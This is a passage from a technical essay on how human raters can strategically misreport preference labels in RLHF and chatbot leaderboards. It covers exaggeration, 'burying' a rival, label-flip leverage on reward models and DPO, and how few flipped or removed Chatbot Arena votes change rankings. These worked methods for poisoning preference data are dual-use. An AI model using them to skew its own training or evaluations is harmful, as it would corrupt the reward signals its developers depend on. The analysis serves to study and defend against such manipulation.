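If a rater's stake v is separate from their choice rate q, the gain becomes s·v·(1 − q). For the medical advice, q is close to 1, so exaggerating gains the rater almost nothing, however large the stake. But a rater with a stake of 10 who picks the better answer only 70% of the time could gain 3s, more than ten times the ceiling. They can get this gain only if they are able to tell which answer is better, as when their mistakes come from carelessness and they could start paying attention.

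### The same result with many queries

Wojtowicz and colleagues extend the analysis from one pair to many. They describe each response by a list of numerical features and assume that rater n's utility is a weighted sum of these features, with weights θₙ. A query z is a prompt with two candidate responses. Subtracting the second response's features from the first's gives α_z, and rater n's utility is α_z·θₙ higher for the first response than for the second.

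The deployed model has its own weights θ. It faces queries drawn at random and picks the first response with probability σ(α_z·θ). Compared with tossing a coin on every query, its value to rater n is the average

Uₙ(θ) = E[(α_z·θₙ)(σ(α_z·θ) − ½)].

Because θₙ is the same on every query, it can come outside the average:

Uₙ(θ) = θₙ·ψ(θ), where ψ(θ) = E[α_z(σ(α_z·θ) − ½)].

Wojtowicz and colleagues call ψ(θ) the model's impact. Its entry for each feature measures how much more or less of that feature people get than if responses were chosen by coin toss. Two models with the same impact are worth the same to every rater, even if they choose differently on individual queries.

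The next step connects the impact to the labels. Let μ_z be the fraction of labels on query z that favour the first response. In this notation, the first-order condition for a reward built from features is

E[(μ_z − σ(α_z·θ̂))α_z] = 0,

where θ̂ are the fitted weights. If training and deployment draw queries from the same distribution, one can rearrange this into

ψ(θ̂) = E[(μ_z − ½)α_z].

This is the impact identity. The left side describes the deployed model's behaviour, and the right side contains only label frequencies. The identity holds even if the fitted model predicts every one of those frequencies wrongly, as it did in the example with fifteen raters.

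Now suppose a rater supplies the same share s of the labels on every query. Each μ_z is then a weighted average of the raters' own frequencies, so the deployed impact is the same weighted average of the impacts that each rater's labels would produce alone. The other raters' part is a constant that the rater can't affect. To find the best report, the rater only has to maximize

s·E[a_z(q_z − ½)],

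where a_z = α_z·θₙ is their utility difference on query z and q_z is how often they vote for the first response.

Suppose the rater labels as if their weights were νθₙ, so that q_z = σ(νa_z). As ν grows, q_z rises wherever the rater prefers the first response and falls wherever they prefer the second, and both changes increase the sum. Any ν above 1 is therefore better for the rater than truthful labelling, and a larger ν is always better still, so there is no best report (Corollary 3 of the paper). But the returns diminish quickly. For a single query with a utility difference of 1, doubling the reported weights gives 56% of the available gain, tripling them gives 82%, and multiplying them by five gives 98%.

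The missing best report is a technicality. In the paper, a report is a finite list of weights, and no finite weights produce a choice rate of exactly 1. A person labeling pairs can simply choose the response they prefer every time. This brings a gain of

s·E[|a_z| / (1 + e^|a_z|)],

which is the two-response formula averaged over queries. The ceiling of 0.28s therefore holds for any number of queries and features.

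That ceiling exists because a pooled model gives the rater only one vote per comparison. Methods that estimate each rater's utilities separately and then add them up can be far more vulnerable to exaggeration. Kleine Buening and colleagues give an example with two raters, whose true weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two responses with features (½, ½) and (¾, 0). Honest reports give the first response a total of 1 and the second ¾, so the method picks the first. In their proof, the first rater reports (1, −1), which makes the method pick the second response and raises this rater's utility from ½ to ¾. The rater could also simply exaggerate by reporting (ν, 0) with ν above 2, since the second response's total of ¾ν would then exceed the first's ½ν + ½. Unless the method limits the size of reports, a large enough ν would override the second rater's honest report, however strong that rater's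 preference.

### When there is nothing left to exaggerate

Corollary 1 is the strategyproofness result described earlier, for raters who always choose the response they prefer. Their honest labels already set each q_z to whichever of 0 or 1 maximizes s·E[a_z(q_z − ½)], so no false label can help them. The result still holds if a rater labels only some queries. Equal labeling shares are needed only for the stronger claim that pooled training is equivalent to drawing one rater and following them on every query.

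In both Corollary 1 and Corollary 3, the rater does best by always choosing the response they prefer. The corollaries might seem to conflict, but they differ only in their benchmark of truth.

Corollary 4 is about how close truthful stochastic labels come to the deterministic case. Let a precision η multiply every utility difference before the rater chooses, so that a larger η means less noise. The deployed impact then differs from its deterministic limit by at most

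A · (the average over raters, weighted by share, of e^(−η·mₙ)),

where A is the average length of α_z and mₙ is rater n's smallest utility difference on any query. If no rater has a difference below 5, then at η = 1 the bound is 0.7% of A. But a single near-tie for each rater ruins it. With a smallest difference of 0.1, the bound is 90% of A, and no two impacts can be further apart than A in any case. Any real dataset surely contains some near-ties, so I don't think this bound has much practical use.

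The gain formula handles near-ties better because a rater can gain little by exaggerating on them. At precision η, a rater can gain at most 0.28s/η by exaggerating, however many near-ties there are. Making raters ten times as precise cuts this maximum gain to a tenth.

Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a penalty on the weights shifts the deployed impact by exactly −ρθ̂. If there is one feature that always differs by one unit, the loss is averaged over comparisons, and the pool is near an even split, a penalty of ρ = 0.1 cuts the gain from exaggerating by about 29%. With several features, the shift depends on all the labels together, so the argument that treats each query separately no longer holds exactly.

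How much of this applies to a language model depends on the assumptions. Assuming linear utilities is less restrictive than it sounds, since one can add features until a weighted sum fits. But Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are exact only if training adjusts the weights on a fixed set of features. Training a language model usually changes the features too, in which case the guarantees apply only approximately. They also acknowledge that developers may not know which queries the deployed model will face.

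Pairwise deployment seems to me the most doubtful assumption. A chatbot composes one answer from an enormous number of possibilities rather than choosing between two candidates. The assumption matches the KL-regularized policy exactly when there are two responses, β = 1 and the reference is uniform. It does not cover a policy that always gives the highest-reward response, under which even a deterministic rater can gain by voting against a strong rival of their favourite.

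### Is it a lie?

Annotation instructions usually call for always choosing the favoured response, which Corollary 3 counts as a misreport. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* told participants to "judge purely on which response you would prefer to receive". The guidelines in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) tell annotators to read both responses carefully and select an option such as "A is Better". Neither tells annotators to occasionally choose the worse response to indicate a mild preference.

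It would be strange to ask raters to satisfy the stochastic benchmark. Whitfill and Slocum note that preference datasets typically contain a single comparison for each pair of responses. To meet the benchmark, a perfectly careful rater would have to deliberately pick the worse response in 27% of the pairs where their utility difference is 1, giving a false answer to the question on the screen each time.

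I don't think "always pick what you prefer" is a lie in the ordinary sense. The overstatement arises because the developer assumes that raters choose noisily, and it arises equally whether a rater is conscientious or scheming. The stochastic benchmark describes how people tend to behave and is a reasonable baseline for measuring how much influence a rater gains by behaving differently, but it doesn't oblige raters to choose noisily. A developer could even embrace the practice, since under the assumptions of Corollary 1 it makes honest voting each rater's best strategy. The drawback is that the labels no longer distinguish a mild preference from a strong one, which matters more when every rater does this.

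When the developer asks how strong a preference is, a rater can exaggerate by overstating it. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants could say that one response was "slightly better" or "much better", so a rater who marks a slight preference as "much better" is saying something false. Overstating a preference can also increase the rater's influence. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) uses a scaled Bradley–Terry loss, which gives more weight to comparisons with stronger reported preferences. Suppose the weights are 1, 2 and 3 for "slightly better", "better" and "much better", and the other raters' weights average 2. A rater with 5% of the comparisons and only slight preferences has an effective share of 2.6% if they report honestly and 7.3% if they mark everything "much better". The increase is in addition to any influence they gain by withholding contrary votes.

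Asking for amounts of money has the same weakness when nobody pays, as in Whitfill and Slocum's data. They suggest dividing each labeler's amounts by that labeler's standard deviation to put everyone on a common scale. This would also cancel any exaggeration that multiplies all of a labeler's amounts by the same factor, but a labeler could still inflate some amounts relative to others. Kaufmann and colleagues get similar protection by ranking preference strength only within groups of comparisons, such as those from one annotator. Both corrections require knowing which person gave each label, information that a pooled reward model ignores.

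## Ranking a rival last: when a false comparison pays

A rater who already picks the response they prefer every time gains nothing by exaggerating. But if the trained model always gives its highest-reward response, even this rater can gain from a tactic that voting theorists call burying. When comparing a strong rival of their favourite with a response they like less than the rival, the rater votes against the rival. This lowers the rival's reward and may let the favourite pass it.

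### Why pooled rewards follow the Borda count

Burying works because of how the pooled model orders responses. Let p(y, c) be the fraction of comparisons between y and c that y wins, and let W(y) be the sum of p(y, c) over all the other responses c. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if training pairs are a uniform sample and each response has its own free reward, then

r(y) > r(y′) if and only if W(y) > W(y′).

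Ranking by W is the same as ranking by Borda count, which is W divided by the number of opponents.

Their proof is by contradiction, but there is a shorter route from the same first-order condition. With uniform pairs and a reward penalty ρ (suitably scaled), the fitted rewards satisfy, for every response y,

ρ·r(y) + sum over c ≠ y of σ(r(y) − r(c)) = W(y).

Add σ(0) = ½ to both sides, so that the sum on the left includes y itself. Then define

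F(t) = ρt + sum over all c of σ(t − r(c)).

The condition becomes F(r(y)) = W(y) + ½. F is the same function for every response and increases with t, so a response with a larger W must have a larger reward. The penalty doesn't change the order of the responses, but unequal sampling can, because each response would then have its own F.

In an ordinary Borda election, each voter ranks the candidates and gives each one a point for every candidate ranked below it. A rater who judges every pair by a single ranking awards points the same way, since each response wins against those ranked below it. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that a response's Borda count is its average percentile in the raters' own orderings. A rater can therefore hurt a response by ranking it lower, and the harm depends on how many places it drops, regardless of what the rater really thinks of the responses that move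 above it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues base their conclusion that annotators have an incentive to misreport on the voting literature, in particular a 1998 article by the philosopher Michael Dummett. They do not work out a case with a reward model. Chatbot leaderboards often fit the same model to votes between AI systems, and *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) hypothesizes that these leaderboards inherit Borda count's weaknesses. Burying is harder there because the systems are anonymous and the voter has to work out which is which. The paper also describes a tactic that requires no false votes, in which the voter asks the kind of question that a favoured system usually answers well, then votes for the better answer.

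### A false vote that changes the winner

Suppose a medical question has three candidate responses. A answers directly, B gives the same answer with many caveats, and C refuses. One rater supplies 5% of the comparisons for each pair and ranks A above B above C. Of the other raters' comparisons, 45% favour A over B, 80% favour A over C, and 80% favour B over C. Each rater, when honest, always labels a given pair the same way.

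If the rater is honest, A beats B in 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.45 = 47.75% of comparisons, and A and B each beat C in 81%, so B ranks first. If the rater instead votes for C over B every time and leaves their other labels unchanged, B beats C in only 76% of comparisons.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed win rate, honest | 1.2875 | 1.3325 | 0.3800 |
| Summed win rate, burying | 1.2875 | 1.2825 | 0.4300 |
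| Fitted reward, honest | 0.449 | 0.518 | −0.967 |
| Fitted reward, burying | 0.435 | 0.428 | −0.863 |

The lie puts A on top, although A wins no more comparisons than before. A's reward falls slightly, because C now looks stronger and beating it raises A's reward less, but B's reward falls much further. If the policy always gives the response with the highest reward, the rater gets A instead of B, a gain of 1 if they value A, B and C at 2, 1 and 0.

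This rater can gain only by lying about comparisons between B and C. They already vote for A in every comparison that includes it, so a false vote there would only hurt A. To close the gap of 0.045, they need to reverse more than 90% of their labels on B and C.

The false labels are hard to spot. The rater's labels all fit the ranking A, C, B, so a developer who checked them for contradictions would find none. A person who really preferred a refusal to a heavily hedged answer would give the same labels.

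In a finite dataset, ranking B last improves A's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. With 2,000 comparisons per pair, and the other raters' labels drawn independently at the rates above, A ranks first about 4% of the time if the rater is honest and about 58% of the time if they rank B last. Each vote for C also raises C's score, which is harmless here only because C is so far behind.

In this example the lie overrides a majority, since 52% of honest comparisons favour B over A. A lie can also restore a majority's choice that would lose under honest comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case with three responses, X, Y and Z. X has a utility of 10 for 60% of raters and 0 for the rest. Y has a utility of 3 for 90% of raters and 1 for the rest, and Z has a utility of 2 for everyone. X beats both others by majority and has the highest average utility, at 6, compared with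 2.8 for Y and 2 for Z. But Y has the highest summed win rate, at 1.3, compared with 1.2 for X, so the pooled model ranks Y first.

This case shows that preference learning can go wrong even with honest data. It also allows burying. A rater who values X at 10 and supplies more than 10% of the comparisons can put X on top by falsely voting for Z over Y. That rater gains 7 units of utility, and average utility more than doubles. Burying exploits disagreements between Borda count and other criteria for the best response, and Borda count is not always right.

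### How large a share burying takes

With m responses, let δ be B's lead over A in the other raters' summed win rates. A rater who ranks A first and B second honestly gives A m − 1 wins and B m − 2, a difference of one. Weighted by the rater's share s, that puts A ahead when

s > (1 − s)δ, which means s > δ/(1 + δ).

If the rater instead ranks B last, A gets m − 1 wins and B gets none. A is then ahead when

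s(m − 1) > (1 − s)δ, which means s > δ/(m − 1 + δ).

Between these two thresholds, the rater gets A by burying but not by reporting honestly. In the medical example δ is 0.1, so the thresholds are 4.8% and 9.1%, and the rater's 5% is just above the lower one.

Extra responses widen this window in a way that depends on how B's lead changes as they are added. The table first shows the case where δ stays at 0.1, then the case where δ grows with the number of opponents so that B's lead in average win rate stays at five percentage points.

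| Responses | Honest, δ = 0.1 | Burying, δ = 0.1 | Honest, 5-point average lead | Burying, 5-point average lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.1% | 4.8% | 9.1% | 4.8% |
| 5 | 9.1% | 2.4% | 16.7% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 4.8% |

Extra responses that everybody else ranks below both A and B leave δ unchanged. Each one gives the rater another pair in which to vote against B, so with ten responses the burying threshold falls to 1.1%. If the average lead stays constant instead, extra responses don't lower the burying threshold, but they make honest votes much less effective. In both cases, a rater who buries can overturn an average lead of up to s/(1 − s). One of the busiest raters in Anthropic's HH data, with about 4% of the comparisons, could overturn a lead of up to 4.2 points this way. With ten responses, the same rater's honest votes could overturn only a lead of less than half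 a point.

Burying B adds the most influence when the rater honestly ranks B high, though such a rater would have been fairly content with B and may have little stake in replacing it. If B is k-th on the rater's honest list, the honest threshold is δ/(k − 1 + δ), which falls as k grows. A rater who truly ranks B last already lowers B's standing as much as they can, so they have nothing to falsify.

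A rater whose favourite has no chance can use a related lie when the contest is between their second choice and the response they like least. Voting for the second choice over the favourite gives that response one more win and lowers the required share from δ/(m − 2 + δ) to δ/(m − 1 + δ). With three responses, this helps as much as burying does, but with ten it makes little difference because the rater's honest votes already give the second choice eight of its nine possible wins.

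All these thresholds assume at least three competing responses. If each prompt has only two, the rater has no third response to place above the rival, so the lie can work only through features that the reward model shares across prompts. A, B and C would then be styles of answer, and the rater would vote for refusals over hedged answers whenever a prompt offered both.

### One label for each pair

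Only a labeler's share of the labels on pairs involving the rival matters. Many datasets have one label per pair, so whoever labels a pair supplies its entire share. Every p(y, c) is then 0 or 1, and W(y) is the number of opponents that y beats. Ranking by that number is the Copeland rule, a voting method that always puts a response first if it beats every other by majority. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, use this property to explain why RLHF works better in practice than its theoretical failures suggest. They recommend reducing multiple labels to a majority vote to get the same property.

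How well a majority vote protects against burying depends on the number of labels per pair. With many labels, the rater in the medical example can't make C beat B with a 5% share. Once their share exceeds 9.1%, their honest votes make A beat B anyway, so burying never helps. With a single label per pair, one rater decides the result alone.

Suppose that every honest label for five responses, A to E, follows the order B, A, C, D, E, so B has four wins and A has three. Since B is unbeaten, a small reward penalty keeps the honest estimate finite. Now suppose one rater, whose favourite is A, labels just two of the ten pairs, B against D and B against E, and falsifies both. Although neither false label involves A, they leave A first with its original three wins, while B, C and D have two each and E has one.

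### Why the strategyproofness result still holds

The rater in the medical example labels deterministically, and Wojtowicz and colleagues find that pooled training is strategyproof when raters do this. The two results are compatible because theirs assumes that the model chooses between pairs of responses, while burying a rival benefits the rater when the policy picks the top response from the whole set.

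Deploying the same fitted rewards in both ways shows the difference. Pairwise deployment draws one of the three pairs at random, and the model chooses between the two responses. Because the fit matches each response's win total, the overall probability of choosing a response is its summed win rate divided by three.

| Deployment | Rater's utility, honest | Rater's utility, burying | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
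| Pairwise choices | 1.303 | 1.286 | −0.017 |
| Top response | 1 | 2 | 1 |

In the pairwise case, the lie only moves probability from B to C, and A's probability stays at 42.9%. With a top-response policy, the small fall in B's total changes the response every user gets. Making C look better doesn't hurt the rater, because the model never gives C.

Burying therefore depends on the jump from one top response to another. A KL-regularized policy smooths this jump, and β determines how much.

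### Lying about weights instead of votes

Kleine Buening and colleagues give counterexamples that show the same tactic in methods that estimate each rater's utility separately. In their two-rater case, described earlier, the first rater has true weights (1, 0) but reports (1, −1), which makes a one-sided response with features (¾, 0) beat a balanced response with features (½, ½).

The false report lowers the first rater's declared value for the balanced response from ½ to 0 and leaves their declared value for the one-sided response at ¾. The rater is pretending to dislike the feature that the second rater cares about. Like burying, the false report lowers the rival's score without raising the favourite's.

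The same false report works against MaxMin-RLHF, a method that picks the policy with the best outcome for the worst-off rater. Suppose the second rater's weights are now (½, ½). If both raters report honestly, the balanced response gives each of them ½ and the one-sided response gives them ¾ and ⅜, so the method picks the balanced one. If the first rater instead reports (1, −1), the balanced response appears to give that rater 0. The one-sided response then has the higher minimum, ⅜ against 0, so the method picks it, and the first rater's true utility rises from ½ to ¾.

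The earlier example, with a feature that nobody values, is the most damaging. Suppose there are eleven raters and the method caps the norm of each rater's weight vector at 10. Ten raters have weights (1, 0, 0), and the eleventh has (0, 1, 0). Response A has features of about (0.990, 0, 0), and response B has (0, 0.1, 0.995). A is worth 9.90 to the ten raters combined and nothing to the eleventh, while B is worth 0.1 to the eleventh and nothing to the others. If the eleventh rater reports (0, 0, 10), B's total under the reported weights becomes 9.95, which beats A's 9.90. The eleventh rater gains 0.1, and the other ten lose 9.90 in total. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a general version of this example to prove that one strategic rater can make the method's result almost arbitrarily bad.

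In a pooled model, the eleventh rater can influence the fitted reward only by voting. Suppose each of the eleven raters labels an equal share of the comparisons between A and B, and honest labels are stochastic. B wins 29% of the comparisons if everyone is honest and 34% if the eleventh rater always chooses B, so A still ranks above B. The eleventh rater could also label pairs that differ only by one unit of the third feature, where the other ten choose at random. Always choosing the option with more of that feature would give the feature a fitted weight of 0.18.

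The limit on each vote makes a rater with a small share of the data much less able to distort the pooled model, but it doesn't make the model strategyproof. In the first example, each rater has half the data. With stochastic labels, the first rater's false report raises the one-sided response's win rate from 47% to 53%, which changes the top response.

### Would another voting rule help?

Replacing Borda count with a better rule cannot completely remove the incentive to misreport. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s, applies to any voting rule that takes a set of rankings and returns one winner. If no voter can ever gain by misreporting under such a rule, then either the rule always follows one fixed voter or at most two alternatives can ever win.

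Pooled training with a top-response policy is a rule of this kind when raters label every pair deterministically and the developer breaks ties in a fixed way. With three responses, any of them can win, and no rater is a dictator unless they supply at least two thirds of the comparisons. Some rater must therefore be able to gain by lying in some situation, as in the medical example. With only two responses, the theorem does not rule out majority voting, which is why a deterministic rater had nothing to gain by lying in the two-response models.

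Siththaranjan and colleagues show which alternatives a developer could build from pooled comparisons. Among rules that award points by rank position, pooled win rates can reproduce only Borda count, but they can also reproduce the Copeland rule, which is not of that type. The theorem covers Copeland too, as the five-response example illustrates. A developer can still choose a rule that is harder to manipulate on the data they expect. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a review of learned voting rules and auctions, An and Du (2026) list robustness to strategic manipulation among the field's open problems.

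A later version of the theorem, which Kleine Buening and colleagues also use, allows a strategyproof rule to choose at random between dictators and rules that choose from a fixed pair. Pairwise deployment is one such rule, because it is equivalent to following a randomly drawn rater on a randomly drawn pair.

However, Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a strategyproof RLHF algorithm with k raters achieves at most 1/k of the highest possible average utility. In their hardest case, each rater has a different favourite that is nearly worthless to everyone else, and all the raters share a second choice that they like almost as much as their favourite. A dictatorial algorithm, which follows only one rater's preferences, would never pick that shared choice.

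The loss may be much smaller with real preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested a strategyproof lottery between raters on human choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses, and it lost only a limited fraction of the best achievable welfare. Their test assumed pairwise deployment, so it doesn't measure how much welfare strategyproofness would lose in a chatbot that always gives its top response.

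## Which comparisons move the estimates most

The rater in the medical example could gain only by falsifying labels on one pair. With more responses, a rater has more pairs to choose from, and some false labels change the estimated reward difference between two given responses hundreds of times as much as others do.

### The effect of one flipped label

Suppose one label on responses i and j changes from i to j. The number of wins for i falls by one and the number for j rises by one. Since the fit matches win totals, the rewards must shift until the predicted totals have changed by the same amounts. For small shifts, the predicted totals change by HΔr, where Δr lists the changes in the rewards and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the pooled loss. Let x be a list with 1 for response i, −1 for j and 0 for every other response. Then HΔr = −x, so

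Δr = −H⁻¹x.

H is invertible once the free constant is fixed, for example by requiring the rewards to sum to zero. Let c be the vector with 1 for A, −1 for B and 0 elsewhere. The difference r(A) − r(B) changes by −c·H⁻¹x, and the absolute value of this change is the comparison's leverage on that difference.

Statisticians call a first-order estimate of this kind an influence function. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) uses influence functions to study chatbot leaderboards, and also covers adding and removing votes. If the model assigned the recorded winner a probability p of winning, removing the vote moves the rewards 1 − p times as far as flipping it. Removing a vote therefore moves the rewards 95% as far as flipping it if the winner had a 5% chance, and 5% as far if the winner had a 95% chance.

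The estimate of a flip's effect is accurate when no single label matters much. If two responses have split ten comparisons evenly, the estimated effect of one flip is 0.400 and the exact effect is log(6/4) = 0.405. The estimate fails when there are few comparisons and they are nearly unanimous. If A has won nine of ten, the estimated effect of flipping the one loss is to raise the reward difference by 1.1, but the flip leaves A unbeaten, so the difference has no finite value.

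### Comparisons as a network

The Hessian describes a network in which each response is a point and each compared pair is a link. A link's weight is the number of comparisons times p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance that one of the two responses wins. A hundred comparisons between evenly matched responses give a weight of 25, but if one response is predicted to win 99% of the time, they give a weight of about 1. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (Bong and Rinaldo, 2022) uses the expected Hessian, called the Fisher information, because it captures both which pairs the data include and how lopsided they are.

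The links between responses act like wires that conduct in proportion to their weight. If one unit of current enters at A and leaves at B, the voltage difference between any two responses is the leverage of a comparison between them on r(A) − r(B). When many strong links connect A and B, current flows easily between them, so the voltage differences are small and no single label changes the estimate of r(A) − r(B) much.

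A comparison can move the estimates a lot when it is one of the few links between two groups. Suppose a dataset contains many direct answers and many refusals, with thousands of comparisons inside each group. Only ten comparisons link the groups. All ten are between the same direct answer and the same refusal, and they split evenly. Flipping one of them moves the estimated reward of every direct answer by 0.405 relative to every refusal. The comparisons inside the groups don't reduce this shift, so a rater who labeled all ten would alone decide how the two groups compare.

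If the responses split into groups with no comparisons between them, no amount of other data can determine how the groups compare, as Bong and Rinaldo point out. They also show that a finite estimate is likely when the comparisons connect the responses well. With m responses and n comparisons, a finite estimate exists with probability at least 1 − 2/√m if the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Fisher information (averaged over comparisons) is at least 2·log(m)/n. This eigenvalue is close to zero when only a few weak links connect parts of the network. A reward penalty ρ also helps when links are weak, because it adds ρ to every eigenvalue of the Hessian and so dampens the estimates most in the directions with the smallest eigenvalues.

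### Why burying has half the leverage

Suppose the data contain N comparisons for every pair of m responses, and all the rewards are nearly equal. Every link then has weight N/4, and for lists that sum to zero, applying H just multiplies by mN/4. The leverage of a comparison on r(A) − r(B) is therefore

|c·x| · 4/(mN).

For a comparison between A and B, c·x is 2 and the leverage is 8/(mN). Flipping the result from B to A takes a win from B and gives it to A, which changes the difference between their win totals by two. For a comparison between the rival B and a third response C, |c·x| is 1 and the leverage is half as large, because flipping the result from B to C takes a win from B without giving one to A, which changes the difference by one. A comparison between two responses other than A and B has no leverage.

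But there is only one direct pair, while m − 2 pairs match B against a third response. For each kind of pair, the table shows how far a rater who supplies a small share s of the labels for every pair can move r(A) − r(B) by reversing all their labels for that kind.

| Responses | All labels on A against B | All labels on B against the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.00s | none |
| 3 | 2.67s | 1.33s |
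| 4 | 2.00s | 2.00s |
| 5 | 1.60s | 2.40s |
| 10 | 0.80s | 3.20s |
| 50 | 0.16s | 3.84s |

With more than four responses, the labels comparing B with the rest have a larger combined effect than the labels comparing A and B directly. They are also the only labels a burying rater can usefully falsify, because that rater already votes for A every time.

### How the choice of pairs changes leverage

With three responses and unequal links, a flip from B to C moves r(A) − r(B) by

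w_AC / (w_AC + w_BC)

times as much as a direct flip, where w_AC and w_BC are the weights of the links from C to A and to B. In the medical example this ratio is 0.51. With 5% of the labels on B and C reversed, the first-order estimate of the total shift is 0.078, and refitting gives 0.076.

A burying rater can also use the ratio to choose the third response, C. If the data often compare C with A but rarely with B, C's estimated reward moves closely with A's, and a vote for C over B has almost the same effect as a vote for A over B. If the data rarely compare C with A, the false vote mostly raises C and helps A little.

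In the next table, the developer has ten nearly equal responses and a fixed budget of 4,500 comparisons, and only the choice of pairs to sample varies. The last column shows the shift if a rater with share s reverses every label that compares B with a response other than A.

| Pairs sampled | Leverage of A against B | Leverage of B against a third response | Total from reversing B's other labels |
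|---|---|---|---|
| All 45 pairs, 100 each | 0.0080 | 0.0040 | 3.2s |
| A against B 980 times, other pairs 80 each | 0.0031 | 0.0015 | 1.0s |
| Nine responses against one reference, 500 each | no such pair | 0.0080 | 4.0s |
| A ring, each response against two neighbours, 450 each | 0.0080 | 0.0009 | 0.4s |

Concentrating comparisons on the two leading responses makes both kinds of flip lose most of their effect on the estimated difference between them, though a burying flip still has half the effect of a direct one. Comparing every response only with a single reference answer makes that difference easier to distort, because the B–reference comparisons are then the only evidence about B. On the ring, burying barely changes the estimated difference between neighbours, but a flip anywhere on the ring can change the difference between two distant responses.

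The developer cannot reduce leverage everywhere just by rearranging the pairs. In a connected network without a reward penalty, the products of each comparison's leverage on its own pair and p(1 − p) add up to m − 1. The average product is therefore (m − 1)/n for any design, so a design that lowers the product for one pair must raise it for others.

Active sampling chooses the next pair by how much information another label would add. Oyarhoseini and colleagues describe a rule, modelled on Chatbot Arena's, that favours the pair whose standard error should fall most. If two pairs are otherwise alike, the rule gives one with 10 comparisons over 900 times the priority of one with 1,000. Over time, this adds labels to pairs that have few, which protects the finished dataset against misreporting. But until then, the rule sends raters the pairs on which their labels can move the estimates most.

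The choice of pairs has a large effect on how useful a label is to an honest developer too. Oyarhoseini and colleagues added twelve comparisons to each of seven datasets to estimate one competitor's score more precisely. When they chose the pairs by influence, the confidence interval narrowed by 0.17% to 0.72% on average, depending on the dataset. With random pairs, it narrowed by at most 0.08%.

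A developer can also change the ranking without anyone changing a label. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential model from the Chatbot Arena data, along with the 6.2% of votes that involved it, 28 of the remaining models changed rank, one of them by ten places.

### Features shared across prompts

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the formula for leverage stays the same except that x becomes the difference between the two responses' features. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) use a related fact about DPO in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. They study log-linear policies, which give each response to a prompt a probability proportional to exp(θ·ψ), where ψ is a fixed list of features of the prompt and response, and θ is the weights that training adjusts.

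Let v be the winner's features minus the loser's, and let z be DPO's current estimate of the reward difference between them. The comparison contributes

−β(1 − σ(z))v

to the gradient of the loss. If someone swaps the winner and the loser, both v and z change sign, and the contribution becomes βσ(z)v. Subtracting the first from the second gives

βv.

Flipping a label changes the gradient by the same amount and in the same direction at every training step, whatever the model's current weights and whether or not it already agreed with the label. The size of the change is proportional to the distance between the two responses' features, so flips on dissimilar pairs shift the gradient most.

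A developer can thus compute how much harm a false label on each pair could do before training, without knowing which labels are false. Yang and colleagues propose removing the K pairs with the largest feature differences, where K is an upper limit on the number of false labels. Any flipped labels that remain can then shift the average gradient by at most K/(N − K) times the largest remaining βv, where N here is the number of comparisons in the whole dataset. The method also discards honest labels, which their analysis counts as a separate error.

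The discarded pairs may be the ones the developer needs most. In *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024) study which pairs to send to raters when labels are expensive and rewards are linear. They point out that comparing two excellent but similar responses teaches the model little, and they choose pairs whose differences together cover the feature space well. The label on a dissimilar pair strongly affects the weights, which makes the pair informative but also makes misreporting it dangerous.

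How much a flipped comparison changes the reward depends on the Hessian as well as the gradient shift. Suppose 990 comparisons differ by one unit of politeness, ten differ by half a unit of legal caution, and the choices in each set split evenly. A flip in the first set shifts the gradient by β and changes the reward's weight on politeness by 0.004. A flip in the second shifts the gradient by only β/2 but changes the weight on legal caution by about 0.8, roughly two hundred times as much. Yang and colleagues' guarantee divides the gradient shift by a lower bound on the curvature of the loss, so the guarantee is weak if the data hardly cover some direction.

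When a language model's features also change during training, flipping a comparison shifts the gradient by β times the difference between the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities. Those log-probability gradients depend on the current parameters, so a ranking of pairs by potential harm can go out of date as the model trains.

### Changing the top of a leaderboard

The clearest measurements of leverage come from leaderboards, where researchers can refit the Bradley–Terry model in seconds. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal changes the top-ranked model. They could not try every set, so they computed each vote's influence on the score difference between two models, removed the most influential votes, and refitted. The refit confirmed every rank change they report.

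In a Chatbot Arena dataset of 57,477 human votes on 64 models, removing two votes was enough to change which model ranked first. The top two models were successive previews of GPT-4, and in the removed votes one of them had lost to Vicuna-13b and StripedHyena-Nous-7B, both much weaker models. According to the formula, upsets like these move the estimates most.

Three other votes decided which model came fifth. In each, Qwen1.5-72B-Chat had beaten one of the GPT-4 previews, and without these votes it fell behind Mistral Medium. Mistral Medium was in none of the three comparisons, but it rose because Qwen lost credit for beating a third model, which is how burying works. In every case Huang and colleagues examined, each removed vote involved at least one of the two models that changed places.

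Oyarhoseini and colleagues extended the search to flipped votes. For each dataset, the table gives the smallest number of removals that Huang and colleagues found and the smallest number of flips that Oyarhoseini and colleagues found. MT-Bench is a set of 80 written test questions, and its human judges were mostly graduate students.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Removals | Flips | Flips as a share |
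|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 3 | 0.005% |
| Chatbot Arena, votes by a language model | 49,938 | 9 | 6 | 0.012% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 15 | 0.014% |
| Vision Arena | about 29,850 | 28 | 25 | 0.08% |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 12 | 0.11% |
| ATP tennis | 278 | 6 | 3 | 1.1% |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 46 | 1.4% |

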